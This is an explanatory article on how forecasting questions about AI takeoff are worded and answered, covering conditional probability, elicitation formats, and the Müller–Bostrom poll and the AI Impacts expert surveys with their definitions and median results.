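# Forecasting questions about AI takeoff that assume human-level AI has arrived

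## What these questions ask and how they are put

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The speed of a takeoff is measured by the length of that period, and forecasters' guesses range from months to decades. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to measure opinion on takeoff by surveying AI researchers and by putting forecasting questions to users of prediction websites such as Metaculus and to superforecasters, who are people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because nobody has yet observed a complete takeoff, most of these questions are conditional, meaning that respondents answer them on the assumption that some other event has happened. Respondents assume that human-level AI has arrived, or AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most mental work, for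 which there is no agreed test), and predict what happens next. It matters a good deal which event they are told to assume, when they imagine it happening, and whether anybody could tell that it had happened.

### Start, interval, end

One forecasting question about AI takeoff is "If human-level AI exists, how likely is superintelligence within two years?" Human-level AI is the starting milestone, from which the respondent counts time. The interval is two years, and the end milestone is superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields.

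To answer, a forecaster has to imagine the day the first machine meets the starting definition and estimate the probability that superintelligence arrives within two years of that day. An answer of 10% implies a 90% chance that the takeoff lasts longer than two years or never finishes. The forecaster is not predicting when human-level AI will arrive, which could be next year or in 2150.

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom asked experts a question of this form in 2012 and 2013. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and to give the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would exist within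 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI's arrival.

Moving either milestone changes the takeoff speed a respondent reports, even if their beliefs stay the same. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also use the term HLMI in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts, but they define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that meet this definition are already much of the way to Müller and Bostrom's end milestone, so a forecast that starts there measures less of the takeoff.

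Tom Davidson's estimates of takeoff speed depend on which start and end points he uses. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do 100%. By that measure, he gives about a 25% chance to a takeoff of under a year and about 50% to one of under three years. His takeoff is slower if he instead measures from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development. He expects AI to take over AI research before the wider economy, so the economy-wide measure starts later, when research is already moving fast. For the period from AGI to superintelligence, his best guess is less than a year, unless people choose to slow down. His full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, concentrates on the run-up to human-level AI because he thinks there is more disagreement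 about that period.

Loose wording can also unintentionally change how long a takeoff people predict. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both "AGI" and "superintelligence" very slippery. She thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely to have a weaker system in mind, which lengthens the takeoff they predict. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence ten years later may not actually disagree with someone who expects AGI in 2035 and superintelligence two years later.

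### What the "if" does

Write A for "human-level AI arrives by 2040" and B for "superintelligence follows within two years". Now imagine 100 equally likely futures. Suppose A happens in 40 of them, and in 10 of those 40 B happens as well. The probability that both happen, P(A and B), is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The 60 futures without human-level AI drop out of the count. In general:

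P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

A sceptic might think that A happens in only 4 futures out of 100, but that B follows in 3 of those 4, perhaps because she thinks only a machine able to rebuild itself could ever reach human level. Her P(A and B) is 3% and her P(B | A) is 75%, so a person can doubt that human-level AI is coming and still expect a fast takeoff if it arrives. If she lets her doubts about A affect her answer, she will write something near 3%, and whoever runs the survey will conclude that she expects a slow takeoff. The formula doesn't work for a person who is certain that A will never happen, because it would require dividing by zero.

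The ratio is the textbook definition of conditional probability. *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability* (Zhao, Shah and Osherson, 2009) tests whether people do anything like that division when they make their estimates.

These questions assume human-level AI has arrived because an unconditional question would mix up the speed of takeoff with its date. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence in 2040. One thinks human-level AI will arrive in 2029 and improve gradually for eleven years, while the other thinks it will arrive in 2039 and take off within a year. If asked only for the date of superintelligence, they would give the same answer. Modellers also separate speed from date. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, presents its forecasts as being about timelines (the time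 until AI can do the work of AI researchers) and leaves takeoff (the time from there to superintelligence) to other models.

The separation is only clean, though, if speed has nothing to do with date.

### Supposing that AGI exists and learning that it has arrived

In standard probability theory, the probability a person gives to B while supposing A should equal the probability she gives to B after learning that A is true, if she learns nothing else relevant.

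People who suppose that something is true do not reliably give the same estimates as people who learn that it is true. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, ran three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. In the first two, students guessed what was on the hidden half of a card, either after seeing the other half or while supposing what it showed. Those who supposed were off by an average of 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 21 in the second, compared with 9 and 13 for those who saw the other half. In the third, students estimated how likely it was that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up his result in another state, one group supposed that result, and a control group was given no other result. Their average estimates were 64%, 53% and 51% respectively, so the students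 who supposed the result answered almost the same as the control group.

The study had only 20 students per group and concerned an election long over, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers. Zhao and her co-authors suggest that the cause is a failure of imagination, and ask whether a person could foresee what else she would believe if lions turned up in her neighbourhood. That explanation seems likely to apply to AI researchers too, because human-level AI is much stranger than Clinton winning Ohio.

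Supposing that AGI exists differs from learning that it does in a second way, which would affect even a perfect reasoner. Anyone who learns that AGI exists will also know what year it is, and the year is evidence about what kind of AI has arrived.

Imagine that only two worlds are possible. In the early world, AGI arrives in 2028, built from software that was already improving quickly, and the chance of superintelligence within two years of it is 60%. In the late world, AGI arrives in 2045 after a long grind, each step harder than the last, and the chance is 10%. A forecaster thinks the early world 40% likely and the late one 60% likely. If she is to suppose that AGI exists at some unspecified time, she has to average over both:

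0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

If AGI arrives in 2028, she can rule out the late world, and her answer becomes 60%. If 2030 passes without AGI, she can rule out the early world, and her answer becomes 10%. In neither case has she made a mistake or changed her mind about how AI works. A question that assumes "AGI at some point" has a different correct answer from one that assumes "AGI by 2030".

Several forecasters expect takeoff to be slower if AGI arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research group, compares worlds in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and gives two reasons to expect this. First, AI can speed up its own progress through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. The fastest of these will probably become available first, so an early takeoff is likely to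 rely on software alone. Second, if each improvement is hard to get, AGI arrives later and progress after it is slower. Davidson's estimates follow the same pattern. His main estimate is that training AGI would take 10^36 arithmetic operations with the methods of 2020. If he lowers that to 10^31, which would bring AGI closer, his probability of a takeoff of under a year rises from about 25% to about 40%.

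*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, estimates how the speed of takeoff is related to when a superhuman programmer appears. The group ran many simulations and measured how quickly AI research accelerated once AI did all of it. In 17% of the runs, the acceleration was at least as steep as in the model behind the group's earlier and more dramatic forecast, *AI 2027*. Among the runs in which a superhuman programmer appeared in 2027, the share was 35%. Learning that this milestone had arrived in 2027 would therefore roughly double the probability of a very steep takeoff.

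That doubling partly reflects the modellers' own assumption that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research judgement. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, is not sure the correlation has the right sign. He points out that if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, so takeoff might be extremely fast. If he is right, news of an early AGI should make people expect a slower takeoff. Either way, the person who supposes and the person who learns the date give different answers unless the date carries no information about speed, which none of these forecasters seems to believe.

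In *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) advise interviewers who elicit probabilities from experts that when one quantity depends on another, they should ask about it separately for each value the other might take. For takeoff, that would mean one set of answers for AGI by 2030, another for AGI in the 2030s, and so on. They count 13 rounds of questioning for three quantities with three possible values each if the quantities depend on one another, and only 3 if they do not. Müller and Bostrom, who promised their experts that the whole questionnaire would take a few minutes, asked about takeoff once, without specifying when human-level AI would arrive.

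### Asking for a probability, asking for a time

Researchers can ask the same takeoff question in two formats. In fixed-interval elicitation, they name a period and ask for a probability, such as how likely superintelligence is within 2 years of human-level AI, or within 30. In fixed-probability elicitation, they name a probability and ask for a length of time, for example how many years after human-level AI the chance of superintelligence will reach 50%. Grace and colleagues call these formats "fixed-years" and "fixed-probabilities". Müller and Bostrom used both in one questionnaire. They asked for the years by which the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, but for takeoff they fixed the intervals and asked for probabilities. Anyone comparing their results on when HLMI will arrive with their results on takeoff speed is therefore also comparing answers given in different formats.

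For a perfectly consistent person the format would make no difference. Her view of takeoff is a single curve, F(t), the probability that the takeoff lasts at most t years. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. Say that her curve is

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

so that the chance of still waiting for superintelligence halves every ten years. Give her fixed intervals of 2, 10 and 30 years and she will answer 13%, 50% and 87.5%. Give her fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and she will answer about 1.5 years, 10 years and 33 years. The first set of answers comes from picking a point on the time axis and reading off the height of the curve, the second from picking a height and reading off the time. All the points lie on the same curve, and with enough of them from either format one could redraw the whole of it.

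Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence never comes. Her cumulative probability then levels off at 80%, so she cannot name a year by which superintelligence is 90% likely. Müller and Bostrom included a "never" box for such cases in their question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Questions about the probability of superintelligence within a fixed period avoid this problem, because she can give a probability for any period.

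Real respondents probably do not have a complete probability curve in mind. Decision analysts have long used both formats, and Abbas, Budescu and colleagues compared them in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008). AI researchers' answers can differ greatly between the two. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, even odds of HLMI were 34 years away in one format and 17 in the other.

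### Four states of a starting milestone

Staël von Holstein and Matheson also describe the clairvoyance test, which checks whether a question is well defined. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows the whole future could answer it with a single number, without asking for clarification. "How many years will pass between AGI and superintelligence?" fails because she would have to ask which system counts as AGI. A precise definition helps, but only the clairvoyant can see when the event happens. For ordinary forecasters, a starting milestone can be in any of four states.

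- It can be still ahead. Respondents then have to suppose it, and unless the question comes with a date, each of them averages over whatever arrival dates he or she finds plausible.
- It can be disputed, with some people holding that it has happened and others that it has not. They then start their clocks on different days, or not at all, and their answers stop being comparable. The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term AGI, which different people define differently, in favour of narrower milestones.
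- It can be secret. One of those narrower milestones is an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company's AI project, which might happen months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Outsiders who count from the announcement will then measure too short a takeoff.
- It can be past, and known to be. The "if" then falls away and what remains is an ordinary forecast with part of the interval already used up: eight months after the start, a two-year question has sixteen months left to run.

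Some people can also know that human-level AI has arrived while others still have to assume it. An engineer at the company that built it may know the exact date it arrived, while a forecaster answering a survey that same week has to treat its arrival as hypothetical.

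## The Müller and Bostrom poll of 2012 and 2013

Before 2012, people who polled AI researchers about human-level AI mostly asked when it would arrive. Müller and Bostrom also asked what would follow within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival. Later surveyors borrowed from their questionnaire. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked a question much like theirs about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but defined the term more strictly.

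### What earlier pollsters had asked

In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published a poll of 67 computer scientists on how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level. At AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, participants voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". No published question from either poll is about how long AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it.

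Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, came closer. In 2009 they asked 21 people at a conference on AGI to estimate when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass for a human), solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and superhuman intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but agreed on little else about the order.

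Subtracting one median date from another in such a poll can give a badly misleading takeoff length. Suppose three people expect human-level AI in 2020, 2030 and 2040, and superhuman AI in 2050, 2031 and 2041 respectively. The median dates are 2030 and 2041, eleven years apart, yet two of the three people expect a takeoff of one year.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, polled 35 people at a conference run by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They had no takeoff question either, but two of their questions contained elements of the later wording. In one, they told respondents to assume that somebody could build human-level AI, then asked what kind of organisation would build it first. In the other, they asked for a milestone that, once reached, would make respondents expect human-level AI within five years. Müller and Bostrom put the assumption and the interval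 into a single question, and measured the interval from the arrival of human-level AI instead of from an earlier milestone.

### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most of them were theorists, and many were critical of grand claims about AI. The second group attended two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, where participants were committed to general intelligence as a research goal. The third and fourth groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

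| Group | Invited | Answered | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but gave 42% of the answers. Müller and Bostrom thought the response was uneven because people in the two conference groups knew who was writing to them, while most of the others probably didn't. A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom wrote to them only once but counted their answers in each group, so the 170 answers probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people.

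### "Most human professions"

Müller and Bostrom wanted to avoid "artificial general intelligence", "singularity" and other terms that respondents would associate with a particular camp. They also thought that mentioning a general "human level" would put people off. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was.

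Müller and Bostrom later wrote that it might have been better to specify how many professions they meant by "most", and whether they were counting professions or the people who work in them. A few common jobs employ a great many people, so a machine that could do the jobs most people have might still be unable to do most of the jobs on a list of occupations.

Respondents found other gaps, which are recorded in *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a page on the website of PT-AI, the Thessaloniki conference series. One anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would count, and thought that if so, machines might already qualify, depending on whether "researcher" is one profession or hundreds. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer pointed out that people keep inventing new professions, so the list will be quite different by the time HLMI arrives, if it ever does. Another participant,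 Caspar Bowden, asked whether the definition required android bodies, since a disembodied AI could be an accountant but not a tennis player.

When takeoff starts depends on which of these readings someone uses. Someone who accepts a bundle of specialised programs as HLMI will date the start early and will expect superintelligence to be far off, while someone who insists on a single system with general understanding will date it later, perhaps when superintelligence is already close.

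The end milestone, a machine that greatly surpasses every human "in most professions", also uses the word "most". (The wording on the form was "any human".) A system far better than every human at 60% of professions and useless at the rest would presumably qualify. If a respondent has the same 60% in mind for both milestones, the takeoff is the time a machine takes to go from typical human performance to far better than every human at a fixed set of jobs. It doesn't include the time needed to spread to the remaining jobs.

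### How far the answers were spread

Across all respondents, the median probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was 10%, and the mean was 19%. For superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, the median was 75% and the mean was 62%.

The mean is above the median for two years and below it for 30 years. Half the respondents gave 10% or less for two years, so the other half must have averaged at least 28% to bring the overall mean up to 19%. A good part of the sample therefore considered a takeoff of under two years a serious possibility. For 30 years, the upper half gave at least 75% and the overall mean was 62%, so the lower half can have averaged no more than 49%.

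The 30-year answers also had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of about 29 points, so many answers must have clustered towards the two ends. Perhaps few respondents were moderately confident, even though the median was 75%.

Some of that disagreement is between the groups. The median for 30 years was 90% among participants from the AGI conferences and between 50% and 60% in each of the other three groups. The pooled 75% therefore depends heavily on how many AGI enthusiasts replied. A plain average of the four group medians would be 64%. Technical experience doesn't explain the difference, because most of the AGI participants and most of the highly cited authors did technical work. People who work on general intelligence may understand it better, or people who expect a lot from it may choose to work on it,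 but the poll results don't show which explanation is right.

Bostrom reported the poll in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion guide to the book, lists the arrival dates for HLMI by group but drops the split for the takeoff figures, giving them only for researchers "in aggregate".

### Respondents who did not believe in HLMI

Some respondents doubted that HLMI would ever exist, but it is hard to tell how many. When Müller and Bostrom asked by what year HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, 28 people (16.5%) ticked "never", which implies only that they put the eventual probability below 90%. Seven people ticked "never" for a 50% chance and two for a 10% chance.

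In an earlier question, though, respondents had chosen from a list of research approaches that might contribute to HLMI, and 17.8%, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Nearly all of those 30 must have either named a year by which HLMI would be 10% likely or skipped the question. Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, complained in his comment that the list needed an option for people who doubted that anyone would achieve the aim. Others who felt the same may have ticked "No method" because it was the closest option.

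The takeoff question came two questions later and had no "never" box. Respondents chose a percentage from a menu that started at 0%. Müller and Bostrom don't report how the respondents who had ticked "never" answered it. They left those respondents out of the average arrival dates, but they give the takeoff averages only for all respondents together. The raw data would show the separate answers, and they wrote that they had put it online, but PT-AI's results page now offers only a reference to the paper.

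An answer to the takeoff question from someone who doubted that HLMI would arrive could mean different things. The computer scientist Mark Bishop, who thinks that no algorithm can supply the understanding that ties separate skills together, wrote that he therefore had to answer "never" to the arrival question and "zero" to the takeoff question. His zero is the probability that HLMI and superintelligence both arrive, not the conditional probability that Müller and Bostrom wanted, which someone certain that HLMI is impossible cannot give.

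A more cooperative doubter might reason that if he turned out to be wrong about machines reaching human level, he would probably be wrong about their other limits too, and enter 90%. Or he might, without saying so, replace HLMI with something he can believe in, such as a collection of specialised programs, and enter 5% because he sees no route from there to superintelligence. PT-AI also records Ziemke's objection to this part of the form. He found it odd to force "non-believers" to assume HLMI and expected their answers to be very difficult to interpret.

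Zeros from doubters could have lowered the 30-year mean a fair amount, but they can't have changed the two-year mean much. If the seven people who never reached even odds on HLMI all answered 0% to both parts, the means for everyone else would be about 20% for two years and 65% for 30 years. If all 30 people who ticked "no method" did so, the means for the rest would be about 23% and 75%.

The firmest sceptics may be missing from the data. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". To learn what such people thought, Müller and Bostrom personally emailed 28 non-respondents to press them for an answer. Three replied, and all of them expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean. Müller and Bostrom report no comparison of takeoff answers. Three people who replied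 when pressed are a poor guide to the views of the 25 who still didn't.

### Whether experts thought a fast takeoff unlikely

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts give a low probability to a fast takeoff but a significant probability to superintelligence within 30 years after HLMI.

If "fast" means under two years, the first part describes the typical respondent fairly well. No group's median was above 15%, even at the AGI conferences. "Low" is a stretch for the upper half of the sample, which averaged 28% or more. Since most respondents expected HLMI decades later (the median date for even odds was 2040), their 10% is mainly a judgement about HLMI in the middle of the century. It may not apply to HLMI in the 2020s if an early arrival would make takeoff faster.

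A takeoff of three or five years would also be fast by most people's standards, but the poll didn't cover those lengths. The median probability rises by 65 percentage points between year 2 and year 30, and the poll doesn't show when in that period. A respondent who expected superintelligence in year 3 could have given the same two answers as one who expected it in year 29. Müller and Bostrom used fixed intervals for takeoff, so they have a median date for HLMI but no median takeoff length. Estimating that length requires fitting a curve between two points.

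Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. Their 30-year result is weaker than that, because the median estimate among the 100 most cited authors was a 50% chance.

The 30-year figure may also reflect risks that have little to do with AI. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", but only for the arrival question. A careful respondent to the takeoff question therefore had to allow for a war, an economic collapse or a ban on further research in the three decades after HLMI. Someone who answered 75% might have been nearly sure that AI would keep improving if people kept working on it, and have assigned the other 25% to the chance that something would stop them.

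## The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In 2016 AI Impacts put its own version of Müller and Bostrom's takeoff question to researchers who had published at NeurIPS (then NIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. It repeated the survey in 2022 and in 2023, when it also invited researchers who had published at four other venues. The three surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents, between 15% and 21% of those invited. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier, but their median answers about what would happen afterwards did not change.

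### Three questions and two starting events

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents have to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the wording of three questions about an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI will speed up its own development. Each respondent got one of the three at random.

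- In the speedup question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They give the probability that machine intelligence will make global technological improvement "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" within two years of that point, and within thirty.
- In the superintelligence question, they make the same assumption and consider the same two periods, but give the probability of machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". A note in brackets explains this as vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.
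- In the argument question, they read a piece of reasoning. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in under five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. Respondents choose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%, for how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct".

Only the superintelligence question is about takeoff in the strict sense. A machine no more capable than HLMI would meet its end milestone if it were vastly cheaper than a human worker. HLMI is cheaper than human labour by definition and computing costs tend to fall, so a respondent could expect a "takeoff" that consists mostly of falling prices.

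The argument question starts from the point when AI does nearly all research and development. That might happen well before HLMI, because HLMI also has to do manual work such as wiring a house, which respondents in 2023 thought was 17 years away. If so, technology could already be advancing ten times faster when HLMI arrives. Someone who expects this could rate the argument highly and still think a further dramatic increase is unlikely in the two years after HLMI. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues nevertheless caption the answers to the argument question as a forecast of what happens within five years of HLMI.

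Respondents placed the two events in the opposite order. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 2016 the people asked about HLMI expected it in 45 years. People asked about particular jobs expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. "Every task" presumably includes an AI researcher's work, so HLMI should not arrive decades before machines can do that work.

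There is a good case for measuring takeoff from the automation of research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed that AI agents would grow from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. Since 82% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2016 worked in academia, a survey of company researchers might have produced higher figures.

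### The medians

Grace and colleagues give these medians, with the number of answers in brackets:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speedup within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Dramatic speedup within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Vastly better machines within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| Vastly better machines within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
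| Argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

The only change is in the 30-year figure for vastly better machines, which rose from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022. The 2016 figure implies a median takeoff of 30 years. The 2022 figures, 10% at year 2 and 60% at year 30, imply a median of about 24 years if the probability rises in a straight line between those points, or about 21 years if it climbs quickly and then flattens. The ten-point increase therefore shortens the implied median takeoff by roughly six to nine years. These conversions are rough because a group's medians need not describe any one person's view.

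Individual answers varied widely. In 2016, a quarter of respondents put the probability of vastly better machines within two years at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. For the speedup within two years, the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 50%.

The median answer to the argument question, "about even chance", covers five years, while the 20% chance of a dramatic speedup covers two, so the answers don't necessarily conflict. The speedup question has no five-year figure, and anything between 20% and 80% would be consistent with its two figures. Interpolating between them gives 26% to 40% at year five, depending on the shape of the curve.

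"About even" also somewhat overstates the answers. In 2023, 23% of respondents chose the lowest band and 24% the next, so 47% were below "about even" and 29% were above it. If the answers inside the middle band were spread evenly, the median would be about 43%, close to the top of the interpolated range.

Wording could explain the remaining difference. The argument is that the feedback loop *could* make progress ten times faster, and a respondent can accept that without expecting it to happen. The two sets of answers are therefore consistent, but answers to the argument question provide little information about how long a takeoff would last.

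### Why the answers stayed put when the date moved

Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of this change came in the fourteen months between the last two surveys. So although answers about takeoff stayed steady over the seven years, the surveys provide only one test of whether expected takeoff speed changes when expected timing does.

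Researchers may hold separate beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive and what will follow it. Someone impressed by ChatGPT, which came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, could decide that human-level AI was closer without learning anything about what comes after it. In Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's models, however, an early arrival tends to go with a fast takeoff. Respondents who shared that view should have raised their two-year probabilities in 2023. If others believed the opposite, which Kokotajlo suspects might be right, the two groups' changes could have cancelled out.

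Another possibility is that respondents gave stock answers, writing 10% for anything that seemed unlikely but not absurd. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The share with a worked-out view of the two years after its arrival was probably no higher.

In October 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods to a related worry that people who write "5%" for the risk of human extinction mean something minuscule. She thinks people who meant that would write 0% or 1%. That is a reasonable reply about tiny probabilities, but many people may still use 10% to mean "unlikely". The FAQ also concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when questions on the same topic are worded differently.

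Even if respondents did think hard, the median of round-number answers can stay the same when many people change their answers. Suppose that 35% of respondents answer below 10%, 30% answer exactly 10% and 35% answer above it. For the median to rise, more than 15% of the sample, over 40 people out of 281, would have to switch from 10% or below to a higher answer.

Grace and her co-authors calculated the HLMI date with a method that detects much smaller shifts than a median does. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. If a few dozen people changed their minds, that year would move slightly, but a median might stay the same. Comparing a date that moved with medians that didn't is therefore partly a comparison of two statistical methods.

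The respondents also differed between surveys. The additional venues in 2023 probably made little difference, because the respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, 58% of the total, had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. But the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for only five years, so about half had started since the 2016 survey. The steady medians come from successive groups of researchers and don't show that individuals kept the same views.

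Stock answers and insensitive medians look like the better explanation, since most respondents had given the subject little thought. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, which could settle part of the question. Because it assigned questions independently, about 170 people in the 2023 survey should have answered both the question about the date of HLMI and the one about superintelligence. If those who expected HLMI early also gave higher odds of superintelligence within two years of HLMI, the two beliefs are linked.

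AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and has published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. If the expected dates for HLMI moved earlier again while the takeoff medians stayed at 10% and 20%, it would be harder to believe that respondents think an earlier HLMI would mean a faster takeoff.

### "Every task" against "most professions"

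Grace and colleagues adapted their definition of HLMI from Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most professions. They noted that the looser definition should, other things being equal, lead people to predict that HLMI will arrive earlier.

Takeoff should look shorter with the stricter definition. For example, if machines can do most professions as well as a typical person in 2040, every task better and more cheaply in 2050, and every profession vastly better in 2051, takeoff lasts eleven years from the 2012 starting milestone and one year from AI Impacts' milestone. A forecaster certain of these dates would put the probability of superintelligence within two years of the starting milestone at 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

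Because HLMI requires machines to match people at "every task", its date depends on the last task they master. Suppose that machines match people at everything but plumbing in 2040, and at plumbing in 2055. They can keep improving at science, law and programming during those fifteen years, and by the time HLMI arrives they may be far better than people at nearly everything except plumbing. Most of what people usually mean by takeoff would then have happened before the period being forecast began.

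The survey results do not show the expected difference. The median probability of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 10% in both Müller and Bostrom's poll and all three AI Impacts surveys. For 30 years, the median was 75% in the earlier poll and 50% to 60% in the later surveys, so respondents gave lower odds when human-level AI was defined more strictly.

Much of this difference probably comes from the AGI enthusiasts who raised Müller and Bostrom's 30-year median. The 100 most cited AI authors, with medians of 5% and 50%, more closely resemble AI Impacts' sample. AI Impacts' respondents gave slightly higher odds than these authors did, as the later starting point would suggest, but only 29 of the 100 replied.

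AI Impacts also changed the end milestone from most professions to all of them. This lengthens the takeoff, while the stricter start milestone shortens it, and the medians don't show how far the two changes offset each other.

The instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" also complicates the speedup question. Under this definition, HLMI can arrive while companies still employ people for everything, but global technology would advance faster only after laboratories and factories had put the machines to work. A respondent who gave a low probability of a speedup within two years may have had no doubts about the machines' abilities and simply expected delays from purchasing departments and building permits.

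### Two milestones about seventy years apart

AI Impacts checked its definition of human-level AI, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by asking some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead. FAOL is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both definitions, respondents have to think about feasibility and ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage. The 2023 survey assigned respondents at random, with 1,714 answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

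The definitions describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, and the FAOL definition itself has machines that "carry out the task". If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or at most soon afterwards. Grace and colleagues report these years for even odds:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
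|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

Respondents to the takeoff questions had to assume that HLMI had arrived and forecast up to 30 years beyond it. If changing "tasks" to "occupations" moves the forecast date of human-level AI by 69 years, the uncertainty about when it arrives is more than twice as long as the longest period they considered.

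The size of the gap is not very reliable. Some respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and in 2023 the FAOL date was 93 years ahead, so the gap depends partly on extrapolation. The curves that Grace and her co-authors fitted also rise to 100% eventually, even for a person who doubts that full automation will ever happen. The two groups' dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, but that ten-year gap is still five times the two-year period in the takeoff questions.

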